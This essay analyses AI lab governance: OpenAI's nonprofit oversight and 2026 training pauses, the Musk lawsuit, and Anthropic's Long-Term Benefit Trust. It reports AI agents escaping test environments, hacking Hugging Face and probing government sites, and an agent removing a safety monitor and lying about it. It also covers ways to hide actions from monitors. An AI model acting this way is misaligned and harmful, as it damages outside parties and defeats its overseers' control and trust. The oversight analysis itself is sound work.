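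Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still serve on both boards. If Kolter and Christiano wanted the Foundation to replace the company's leadership, they would need four of those nine for a majority, and the four would be voting against colleagues or themselves. Two members without a seat on the company's board have more influence on the SSC than on the Foundation's full board.

*Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) warns of a meaningful risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI "in the very near term." Christiano joined even though he thought the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He wrote that outsiders should judge developers by behavior they can verify.

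### Whether the control is real

Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory," because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organize Not For Private Gain, considers the power to hire and fire directors much weaker when the two boards are almost identical. Not For Private Gain adds that if the directors put the company first, that power would mainly protect them from large shareholders. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit partly to fend off a takeover bid from Musk.

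OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance." Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, called the result the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry. Some critics saw gains too. Hedley welcomed the mission-only rule and the SSC's power to halt a release, and Not For Private Gain called the outcome a substantial improvement on the first plan, though still contrary to the charity's mission. Todor Markov, another former employee, thought the directors' duty to the mission partly made up for the overlap, because the attorneys general can enforce that duty.

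The critics are probably right about most decisions, but less so about safety. A director on both boards has conflicting duties when OpenAI sets prices or plans a share sale. On safety questions, the director's legal duty is the same on both boards. The overlap also lets directors learn more about the business than the directors of 2023 did, but it makes it harder for them to act against the company's interests.

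The independence of OpenAI's directors is also hard to measure. A majority of the company's directors must be independent, but the company's own board decides who qualifies. The *OpenAI Report Card* notes that Adam D'Angelo, whom OpenAI lists as independent, owned shares in the chipmaker Cerebras when OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with it. Taylor runs Sierra, an OpenAI partner. These interests give both men a reason to want OpenAI to keep growing, though they don't prove that either would approve an unsafe model.

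### Who can enforce the terms

Bonta can take a dispute over the agreement to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement without his consent. Both attorneys general can also sue if the Foundation's directors neglect its charitable purpose, in principle even for approving a dangerous model for commercial reasons. The Foundation can enforce its contract with the company. Shareholders can sue over the balance that PBC law requires, but they would rarely want to enforce a rule that requires directors to disregard shareholders' financial interests. Users, employees and the wider public have no role in the agreement.

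Enforcement therefore depends heavily on two elected officials with many other duties. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General, 2025), Bonta presented OpenAI’s commitment to stay in California as one of his gains, alongside the priority for safety. He had to weigh the state’s economy against the risk of a confrontation, and a future attorney general may weigh them differently.

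By mid-November 2026 Bonta, the California Attorney General, had sued both the Foundation and OpenAI Group over the attack on Hugging Face. *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped, and that it has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It also accuses OpenAI of answering Bonta's subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. If that is true, a year of scheduled meetings had not given him the information he considered necessary.

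Bonta brought the case under California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which also apply to companies with no charitable parent. The case does not yet test the mission-only rule or the SSC's powers. But he named the Foundation as a defendant alongside the company. He also supported his case with a warning from current and former employees that matches Christiano's statement word for word.

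Other states are also using consumer law. Stan (2026) reported in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* that by June 2026 a coalition of 42 attorneys general was investigating OpenAI's user safety, data practices and child protection. OpenAI's IPO filing was a confidential first step toward a stock market listing.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, who had donated about $38 million in OpenAI's early years, sued in 2024 to enforce the charity's purpose. He accused Altman and Brockman of enriching themselves by turning a charity into a business. Three of his original 26 claims sought to recover money on the nonprofit's behalf. According to a court filing by OpenAI (2026), the court dismissed those three because he had no *standing*, or legal right, to sue on its behalf.

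Musk therefore needed a right of his own. He argued that his gifts had created a *charitable trust*, a binding arrangement to use them for a particular purpose, and that OpenAI had to remain a nonprofit and share its technology openly. According to Fortune (2025), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers indicated in early 2025 that she would be inclined to block the restructuring if such a trust existed, but without one, Musk could not challenge it. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reported that she called the trust question a "toss-up" and refused to stop the restructuring before trial.

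In January 2026 the judge let Musk's charitable trust claim go to trial. She found the evidence unclear but held that Musk had not lost standing by donating through an intermediary, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. Days into the trial, the two sides still disputed whether OpenAI had "solicited" his gifts. Musk argued that solicitation would give him a right to sue under a California statute (MLex's *Musk, OpenAI file trial briefs on key charitable trust dispute* (2026)).

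The verdict did not resolve these questions, because the jury found that Musk had sued too late. The nine jurors reached that finding unanimously on May 18, 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation. The jury was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed Musk's claims, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* (2026). Musk had asked for more than $100 billion for the nonprofit and for the removal of Altman and Brockman. In a post quoted in CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, he called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal.

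Musk is right that the court never decided whether OpenAI broke a charitable trust, or whether a donor in his position could enforce one. But the time limit for suing is a serious obstacle for any donor to a charity that changes gradually. The cutoff dates for his three remaining claims fell between August 2021 and August 2022, according to International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*, and the jury found that any harm to him occurred before those dates. All three preceded ChatGPT's release and came more than three years before the recapitalization. A donor who sued that early would have had to prove that a small for-profit subsidiary, still under the nonprofit's control, had already betrayed the charity's purpose.

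## OpenAI's training pauses in 2026

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models under test had left their environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. By then, the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee had for about nine months held a contractual power to halt a release. After the disclosure, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training, and it paused training again in September. The company has published very little about who made these decisions, though it has explained in some detail what it paused and why.

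### From May to July

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed in late May that an agent was reaching the internet when it was not supposed to. On July 5, after agents had caused an outage, the security team opened an incident, fixed the problems it found and let cybersecurity tests resume. The leaders handling that incident did not understand the significance of what the internal team had seen in May.

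Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had broken in. OpenAI's own alert came on July 19. Staff began stopping the tests that day and traced the activity to Hugging Face on July 20. The models had also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

OpenAI's managers had the authority to stop the tests on July 5, but they lacked the information that would have given them a reason to. The company used *chain-of-thought monitoring*, in which other AI systems read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, on many of its training runs but not on these tests. According to a Reuters report in Business Standard, *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack*, the company also often ran several evaluations at once, which produced more data than employees could keep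 up with. In Aghion and Tirole's model, overloaded superiors lose real authority, and at OpenAI this loss began well below the chief executive.

OpenAI has conceded that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals. That supports the claim in Attorney General Bonta's lawsuit that the company missed signs of escape, but not his alternative claim that it ignored them.

### What stopped, and for how long

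Most of the pauses concerned *reinforcement learning* (RL), the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever behavior earned a high score. The table combines OpenAI's statements from August to October.

| Work that OpenAI stopped | Start | Restart | Reason given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Research runs in which frontier models could run code or use internet tools | Right after the incident | Case by case | The Hugging Face incident |
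| RL on the latest models meant for release | Not published | After two weeks | Time to secure research systems and extend monitoring |
| The largest planned RL run | Before August 18 | August 28 | Need for more evidence of alignment and a safer training environment |
| Work on Astra, an upcoming model, that fell short of new security rules | August 7 | As each piece of work met the rules | Possible "Critical" cyber capability |
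| RL and internal use of frontier models | About September 20 | October 1 | A research model had gained limited internet access |

OpenAI announced the first RL pause on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), but did not answer Reuters' questions about when the two-week pause had begun. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, so the pause was narrower than the word implies, as eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* noted. Anthropic also slowed training in some environments after finding its own models had taken unauthorized actions, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

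OpenAI announced its second pause on September 25, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites over the summer. In one case, agents found developer keys at the Department of Education, though they collected only public data. An Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026), linked the pause to the disclosure. But on October 23, OpenAI said the trigger was the research model that had reached the internet in September, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

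The dates fit the October account better. According to a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, training resumed on October 1, 11 days after the pause began, so the pause must have begun around September 20, five days before the public heard of it. OpenAI may already have known about the government websites by then, so both events could have contributed to the pause.

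Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments and repaired the flaws they found. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies AI risk, reported in October that their pilot review had found further weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two nonprofits it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, The Straits Times reported.

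### Astra and the Critical threshold

On the night of August 6, OpenAI concluded from tests and expert assessments that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in Astra. It published this conclusion the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face incident.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level if it can, without human help, find unknown security flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working attacks. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI had rated its earlier models no higher than "High," one level down.

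On September 1 the company confirmed the Critical rating, its first for any model, and judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives some of the evidence. Astra refused 91.5 percent of a set of disguised requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59 percent for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests designed to draw a model into attacking the surrounding systems instead of solving its task, Sol without its usual safeguards attempted an attack 56 percent of the time, and Astra never did.

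OpenAI released Astra within days. The zero result was encouraging, but OpenAI had built the tests around the last incident, and a model can pass those and still misbehave in some other way. In October the company disclosed that an Astra agent had removed a safety monitor from code and lied about it, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026).

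It is unclear how long the finding delayed Astra, because OpenAI had not announced a release date. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company voluntarily told the White House it planned to delay the release. The model went on sale roughly a month after the finding.

### Who made the decision

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group, a group of senior staff, reviews the evidence about a model's capabilities and safeguards and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then decides. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can review that decision and ask for information, and the board can reverse it. Since the recapitalization, the SSC has also been able to halt a release itself.

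OpenAI published four posts about the incident and Astra between August 7 and September 1. The table compares them with the framework.

| Level | Role on paper | Recorded in the four posts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety Advisory Group | Reviews the evidence and recommends | No mention, though "expert assessments" informed the August finding |
| Chief executive or his delegate | Decides | Only "we," with no name or office |
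| SSC | Reviews, and can halt a release | No mention of an order, a review or a meeting |

The posts therefore don't show whether the SSC did anything. It may have privately examined the Astra evaluations and agreed to the release. OpenAI's agreement with California does not require the company to notify the attorney general of a risky release or to publish the committee's view of one. But Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed in its most dangerous category, and the company's explanation for releasing it does not mention the committee, which had the power to stop the release.

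Management probably decided on the pauses. Altman announced the first one, writing that OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment," as quoted in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026). Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, and Mia Glaese, the head of research, explained it to reporters. If so, executives could also decide when to resume training. When OpenAI restarted its largest run on August 28, it said new safety and security requirements were in place but did not say who had checked them. The second pause began about 23 days later.

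The April 2025 version of the framework also required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards for that level. In August the company wrote stricter security rules and paused only the Astra work that did not yet meet them. This arguably satisfied the requirement, but OpenAI wrote the rules, decided which work met them and later judged the result sufficient, all in less than four weeks and, as far as its posts show, without needing anyone else's approval.

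### The price of monitoring and the 30-minute rule

OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research," but it gave no dollar figure. It did report that its monitors use roughly 20 percent as much compute as the *inference* (running a model to produce output) that they monitor.

OpenAI does not monitor everything this way, so the monitors use less than 20 percent of its total compute. Even if only a tenth of the total went to inference under such monitoring, the monitors would take another 2 percent, about the same share as the whole Superalignment team received by its members' highest estimate. OpenAI now requires this monitoring for all RL training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as Sol use tools. For Astra, it covers all tool use.

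The system is supposed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

This could prove the summer's most important change in authority. At the invented company Halden, the launch went ahead unless someone senior decided to stop it. OpenAI's rule makes stopping the default and requires anyone who wants to continue to justify it. The rule also gives the decision to the people looking at the evidence. It resembles Aghion and Tirole's exception for ruinous projects, in which approval waits for evidence.

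The rule applies only to what an agent is doing at the time, so worrying test results that build up slowly would not trigger it. Responders are "expected" to pause, which leaves some room for a manager to object, though OpenAI says it has also written clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. It has not published their names or positions.

The rule also depends on the monitoring system detecting misbehavior. OpenAI found that its present system would have paged the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI had improved the system using what it learned from that incident, so the next incident would be a harder test. Company officials acknowledged to reporters that how well the monitoring works was an open question, because a model may not write down a plan to break the rules.

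### Whether the framework worked

The case that it did rests on Astra. In 2023, OpenAI had written down what it would do if a model approached dangerous capabilities. When tests suggested that Astra had, the company announced it within a day, restricted the work and spent several weeks on safeguards before the release. No outsider had to discover the problem, and nobody outside OpenAI is known to have been harmed by Astra at that point. Executives were trying to beat a competitor and preparing for a stock market listing, so they had obvious reasons to dispute the test results or call them preliminary, but they accepted a delay.

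The Hugging Face incident supports a less favorable reading. OpenAI let the tests resume after a warning in May and again after an outage in July. It stopped them only when its alert sounded, after the models had been inside another company's systems for about a week. The model mainly responsible was an internal research model comparable in scale to Sol, which OpenAI had rated High. The Critical threshold therefore did not protect against it, and a review before launch would not have caught it either, because OpenAI never meant to sell the model. OpenAI applied safeguards to customers' use of Sol that it did not apply to its own tests.

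OpenAI denies that it was merely reacting. It told reporters that the August measures were part of a wider tightening of standards, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). But at the same briefing, Glaese said that everything the company was doing was meant to prevent "something like Hugging Face from happening again," as quoted in Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents*. OpenAI is also rewriting the Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as release, which suggests that the old version had not dealt with the summer's problems.

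Each reading fits a different part of the record. The framework prompted the restrictions on Astra, while harm to an outside company prompted the first pause in RL. The two influences are hard to separate completely because the Astra finding came only 17 days after the disclosure, when OpenAI was under intense scrutiny. Nobody can know whether OpenAI would have been as cautious about Astra without that scrutiny.

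The September pause is the best evidence that OpenAI learned something. By its own account, the company stopped training and internal use of its frontier models because a model had gained access to the internet, even though the access was limited and the incident was already contained. In early July, by contrast, it had let tests continue after more serious signs. OpenAI also warned that it expected to "hit pause" again.

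### Pachocki's proposal for common limits

A company that pauses alone risks losing ground to competitors that don't. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each does better by defecting, whatever the others do. By the end of July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition asking the US government to support an international system for slowing AI development.

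In September, Pachocki argued that no laboratory should keep scaling up at maximum speed and warned that monitoring was getting harder as models learned to reason without putting their reasoning into words, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. On November 22, he proposed that developers agree on limits that none would cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. He thought AI might bring fundamental advances in training methods as early as 2027, and that safety work might not keep up.

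The limits would rest partly on *perplexity*, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Models read text in pieces called tokens. If a model gives probability *p*ᵢ to the token that actually comes next at position *i*, its log-perplexity over *N* tokens is

−(1/*N*) Σ log *p*ᵢ.

A lower number means better predictions. On OpenAI's main test data, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. With natural logarithms, a score of 0.99 means the model was on average as uncertain as if choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens. The Vanguard USA reported that OpenAI's models began solving open problems in mathematics at about 0.76, or 2.1 tokens, and that the company expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

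Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, acknowledged that publishing these scores helps competitors see where OpenAI stands but thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify it. If a company agreed on a limit in advance, an executive would also not have to decide, days before a launch, whether the latest test results were worrying enough to delay it.

Perplexity has serious weaknesses as a limit, several of which Pachocki listed himself. Developers use different training and test data, and reasoning at length before answering makes a model more capable without changing its perplexity. thezvi points out that OpenAI's scores barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, because most of the progress came after the first stage of training. A limit set just below GPT-4's score would have missed most of that progress. Both of OpenAI's pauses in 2026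 also concerned reinforcement learning, which happens in those later stages. Pachocki proposes combining perplexity with other measurements, which he has not yet specified.

Microsoft's AI chief objected that different labs' scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. OpenAI's test data come from its own internal code, so competitors could not run the same test. A common limit would need test data that every developer accepted, that none had trained on, and that an independent party held.

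Altman endorsed the proposal, but it sets no initial limit or starting date, according to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. It also doesn't specify the safety milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). Altman suggested building on an accord that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed at the White House on September 29. President Trump called that accord "morally binding," according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*, so a company that broke it would face no legal penalty.

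## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and its classes of shares

OpenAI's managers seem to have decided for themselves when to pause training in 2026 and when to resume. Anthropic's managers answer to a board whose majority is chosen by the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), which has up to five trustees with no financial stake in the company. The trustees can elect and remove directors, but they cannot stop a training run, hold back a release or, as NDTV Profit pointed out, dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. A majority of the directors could do all three. The trust's power over a release therefore depends on how many directors it can rely on and on who can abolish the trust.

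### The 2023 design

Anthropic's first investment documents, from 2021, provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that was not due to elect a director until 2023. In the meantime, the company redesigned the committee with help from lawyers and governance scholars who looked for weaknesses in the plan.

The result was a *purpose trust* under Delaware common law. Most trusts hold property for particular people, but a purpose trust exists to pursue an aim. Anthropic said in 2023 that the LTBT has the same purpose as the company. Its trustees must ensure that Anthropic responsibly balances its stockholders' financial interests with its public benefit and the interests of people its conduct affects. The trustees therefore have to give profit some weight, while OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission when they decide on safety. However, Anthropic's trustees gain nothing when its share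 price rises, while the OpenAI Foundation owns about a quarter of OpenAI and so benefits when OpenAI's value rises.

The trust gets its power from a special class of stock, Class T (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). Class T let the trustees elect more directors as time passed and Anthropic raised money, reaching a majority within four years. It also entitled them to notice of actions that could significantly alter the company. Investors received their own new board seat at the same time. Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors.

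Anthropic argued that ordinary corporate governance serves the public less well as a company's effects on outsiders grow, and it expected AI's effects to be unprecedented. It saw no conflict between profit and public benefit in most daily decisions and did not expect the trustees to intervene in them. It wanted the trustees to act in extreme events. For example, they could make sure that executives had reason to test models for catastrophic risks, or to secure them against foreign states, rather than prioritize being first to market. Anthropic called the trust an experiment and said it was not ready to recommend it to others.

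After OpenAI's crisis in November 2023, investors and clients asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there. TIME reported that he told them it couldn't. Amodei was more cautious, saying that Anthropic's checks and balances made it "much harder." But a trust that elects directors doesn't stop employees from threatening to leave, which is how OpenAI's staff forced its board to back down.

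### How the trust filled its seats

TIME reviewed Anthropic's incorporation documents in May 2024 and reported that the trust elected one of five directors at that time. It was due to elect two from July and three from November. Under a clause quoted on the forum page *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, the final increase would come in May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever was earlier.

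| Date | Seats due to the trust | Directors the trust had chosen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 2024 | 1 of 5 | Jay Kreps, chief executive of the data company Confluent |
| November 2024 | 3 of 5 | Kreps |
| May 2025 | 3 of 5 | Kreps and Reed Hastings, chairman of Netflix |
| April 2026 | A majority | A majority, once Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drugmaker Novartis, had joined |

When Hastings joined, the other directors were Kreps, Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and the investor Yasmin Razavi, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Netflix chairman Reed Hastings joins board of AI giant Anthropic* (2025). The trust had appointed two of the five directors, six months after it was due to have appointed three. Ewan Kingston, a business ethicist, quotes Anthropic's announcement of April 14, 2026, that trust-appointed directors made up a majority of the board. That was about 17 months later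 than TIME's schedule, but within the four years Anthropic had promised.

It is unclear whether the trustees were slow to choose a third director or the company was slow to open a seat. A third trust director in 2025 would have had to replace one of the Amodeis or Razavi unless the board grew. The board did grow, to seven seats, and the Amodeis kept theirs. OpenAI similarly met its own requirement for separate directors by adding people rather than asking anyone to step down.

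The trust has mostly chosen experienced executives. Narasimhan has worked on the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines, as Daniela Amodei noted in Asia Today's *클로드 개발사 앤트로픽, 제약사 노바티스 CEO 이사 선임…AI·건강 시너지*. Drug companies need a regulator's permission before they sell a medicine, so he is used to having to produce evidence before a launch. He and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official, make up the board's safety and risk committee, according to KSL. Unlike OpenAI's safety committee, it is not known to have the power to halt a release.

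### The trustees and their record

Only one of the first five trustees, Paul Christiano, was an alignment researcher. Jason Matheny ran the RAND Corporation, a research institute with long experience in national security. Kanika Bahl and the trust's chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, came from global health and development charities, and Zach Robinson was interim head of Effective Ventures US, a charity. Christiano resigned from the trust before joining the US government's AI Safety Institute in April 2024, and is now on the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee.

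Shah still chairs the trust. The other trustees named around the time of the listing were Richard Fontaine, a national security expert, Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* reported that Stubbs joined on October 21, 2026. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a specialist in law and international affairs, had joined in January. If he still serves, the trust has its full five members, none of whom is known for research on aligning AI. thezvi concluded from the prospectus that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body."

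Choosing good directors takes judgment about people more than knowledge of AI, and Bernanke has more experience than most researchers of making decisions under pressure. But if the trustees had to decide whether to replace a director who approved a launch despite a worrying test, they would have to understand the test or trust somebody who does. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, trustees who know much less than the executives will usually do best to accept the executives' view, whatever their formal rights. A trustee like Christiano could at least have told the others which questions to ask.

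The trust is known mainly to have elected directors and new trustees. Anthropic says the trust also advises the board and executives on how to increase AI's benefits and reduce its risks, but that advice is mostly private. The trustees are not known to have removed a director or forced a delay against the executives' wishes.

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told NPR that agreement between the trust and the founders had helped them delay the release of Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. He added that Anthropic felt it was "leading the pack" at the time, according to WXXI News. The episode is weak evidence of the trust's power, because the founders also wanted the delay and probably expected it to hurt Anthropic less than it would have hurt a company that was behind.

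### Five classes of shares

Before going public, Anthropic reorganized its stock into five classes. The table is based on press accounts of the prospectus, mainly in Financial Express and NDTV Profit, and on thezvi's reading of who holds the less familiar classes.

| Class | Held by | Votes | Claim on profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share; together 49.9 percent on general matters | Yes |
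| N | Mainly strategic partners, including Amazon and Google, and a public benefit fund | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The trust, which has a single share | Elects and removes the Class T directors | No |
| F | Founder LLC, a company owned by seven co-founders, which has a single share | 50.1 percent on general matters | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

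Class N shares generally turn into Class A shares when the holder sells them to an unrelated buyer. The trust cannot sell its Class T share.

Before the Class F share, Anthropic's leaders had no extra votes, and their stakes were relatively small for technology founders, according to The Information. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the seven founders' stakes of more than $20 billion each come to roughly a tenth of the company. Together with the Class F share, these stakes give them about 55 percent of the votes in elections for directors outside Class T and on most shareholder proposals. Issuing more Class A shares would not reduce the Class F share's 50.1 percent of those votes.

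Founder LLC decides by majority, with one vote per founder, so any four founders can direct the Class F share, as Protos noted. Those four might own little more than 5 percent of the company. Dario Amodei cannot direct the share alone, and four of the other founders could use it against him.

Founders can lose their place in Founder LLC if they sell too many shares, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. A founder must therefore keep a large financial stake in Anthropic to help guard its mission, while a trustee must have none. Anthropic reasons that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission." They have also pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity. This weakens their personal motive to raise the share price but doesn't remove it, since a higher price also means more money for the causes they support.

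Few investors seem to have worried about Anthropic's governance. Todd Underwood, a former engineering leader at the company, took many calls from investment managers before the listing, but few of them asked about it, according to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026). They may have had confidence in the founders, or assumed that the trust would never cost them money.

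### A vote on a disputed release

Press accounts differ on how many directors the trust elects. WXXI News and The Straits Times put the number at four of seven. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, a wire report in La Nación, puts it at three. Shareholders elect another three, all of whom the founders can choose because they hold 50.1 percent of the votes. The trust nominates the seventh director but can't appoint or remove them without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which, according to the report, the founders were expected to control. The accounts are compatible if the first two count the seventh seat as the trust's.

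Suppose Anthropic's executives want to launch a model next week, but the directors chosen by the trust want two more months of tests, and one of those directors proposes that the board order a delay. Assume that every director attends, that the motion needs more votes for than against to pass, and that the directors vote with whoever chose them, except the seventh, who could vote either way.

| Seats filled | Seventh director | For delay | Against | Result |
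| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All seven | Sides with the trust | 4 | 3 | The board orders a delay |
| All seven | Sides with the founders | 3 | 4 | The motion fails |
| Six, with the seventh seat vacant | None | 3 | 3 | The motion fails |
| Six, with a shareholders' seat vacant | Sides with the trust | 4 | 2 | The board orders a delay |
| Six, with a shareholders' seat vacant | Sides with the founders | 3 | 3 | The motion fails |

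The last two rows roughly match the position in September 2026. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that one of the seven seats was empty, and the draft prospectus described in The Straits Times named only the two Amodeis for the three seats that shareholders fill. With that seat empty, the founders needed the seventh director to reach a tie. Once they filled it, the seventh director could give either side a majority.

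If executives may launch a model unless the board objects, a 3–3 vote allows the release, but if they need the board's approval first, the same vote blocks it. The founders could produce such a tie without persuading anyone, by waiting for the seventh director to leave and having the committee refuse every replacement the trust proposed. A rule requiring the board to approve the most dangerous releases would therefore help the trust about as much as a secure fourth seat.

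The trustees could replace the three directors they elect alone with people determined to delay the launch, but they could not remove the seventh for siding with the founders without the committee's consent. Jesse Fried, the Harvard law professor who wrote with Reiter about mission guardians, told The Irish Times that the changes had "watered down" the trust's authority without fundamentally changing how the company is governed. That seems right while the seventh director is independent of both sides. In a serious conflict, though, the result would depend on whether the trustees had three secure votes or four.

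By the same arithmetic, the three directors whom the trust elects could not dismiss Dario Amodei if every other director voted to keep him. At OpenAI in 2023, four of the six directors were enough to remove Sam Altman.

Real directors may not vote in blocs. They owe their duties to the company and its stockholders, not to whoever elected them, and Gadinis pointed out that the trust cannot determine their everyday decisions. A founder might also vote for a delay, as the founders' caution over Mythos suggests. The table is a guide to the case Anthropic built the trust for, where the people running the company no longer want to be careful.

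### When the founders leave

The founders' extra votes are temporary. A transition begins when two or fewer co-founders or their successors remain in Founder LLC, and the Class F share ends about three years later, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). Members leave if they quit, die or sell too much stock, and they can lose their place for misconduct or other "cause." If five of the seven had left by 2035 without successors, the Class F share would end in about 2038, and the employees' Class E shares would expire with it.

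Anthropic's board would then divide into three groups of similar size, with one group elected each year for a three-year term. Companies once commonly used such a *staggered board* to discourage hostile takeovers. If a bidder bought most of the Class A shares, and each group contained one of the three shareholder-elected directors, the bidder would need three annual elections to replace them all. Directors chosen by the trust would still hold a majority.

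The trust would be stronger once the founders leave, because no group of founders could outvote everyone else. thezvi expects it to run Anthropic from then on. But many of the decisions that worried Anthropic in 2023 may come much sooner, while the trust still has to share power with the founders.

### How the trust can end

Under Anthropic's 2023 design, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority rose as the trust gained seats. Anthropic defended this "failsafe" by saying that it was unlikely to get an experimental structure right on the first try and would need less room for correction as it learned.

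Before the listing, Fried and Reiter considered Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's, though they didn't think it had resolved the conflict between investors and mission guardians. Fortune reported that the main difference they identified was this power of investors to end the trust. Investors who can remove a guardian have less reason to fear that it will destroy the company's value, but the same power is a defect for anyone relying on the trust to resist investors.

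According to WXXI News, dissolving the trust now requires the agreement of all seven co-founders and a majority vote of shareholders with voting rights, so outside investors can no longer do it alone. Any one founder can block dissolution, even though any four can direct the Class F share on other matters. If this is the only way to end the trust, the new rule protects it from investors better than the old one did, and removes part of what Fried and Reiter liked about the structure.

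The rule gives less protection against the founders. If the Class F share counts toward the shareholder vote, the founders already have 50.1 percent, and the second condition adds nothing to the first. If it doesn't count, they would need other shareholders' votes. Founders and employees together own perhaps a quarter of the company, so on ordinary shares alone the founders would probably need some outside investors as well as the employees. But thezvi reads the prospectus as letting the founders overrule the trust with the employees' support, and the Class E shares, which vote only on special matters, probably make this possible. Business Standard described them as tie-breakers on some corporate issues.

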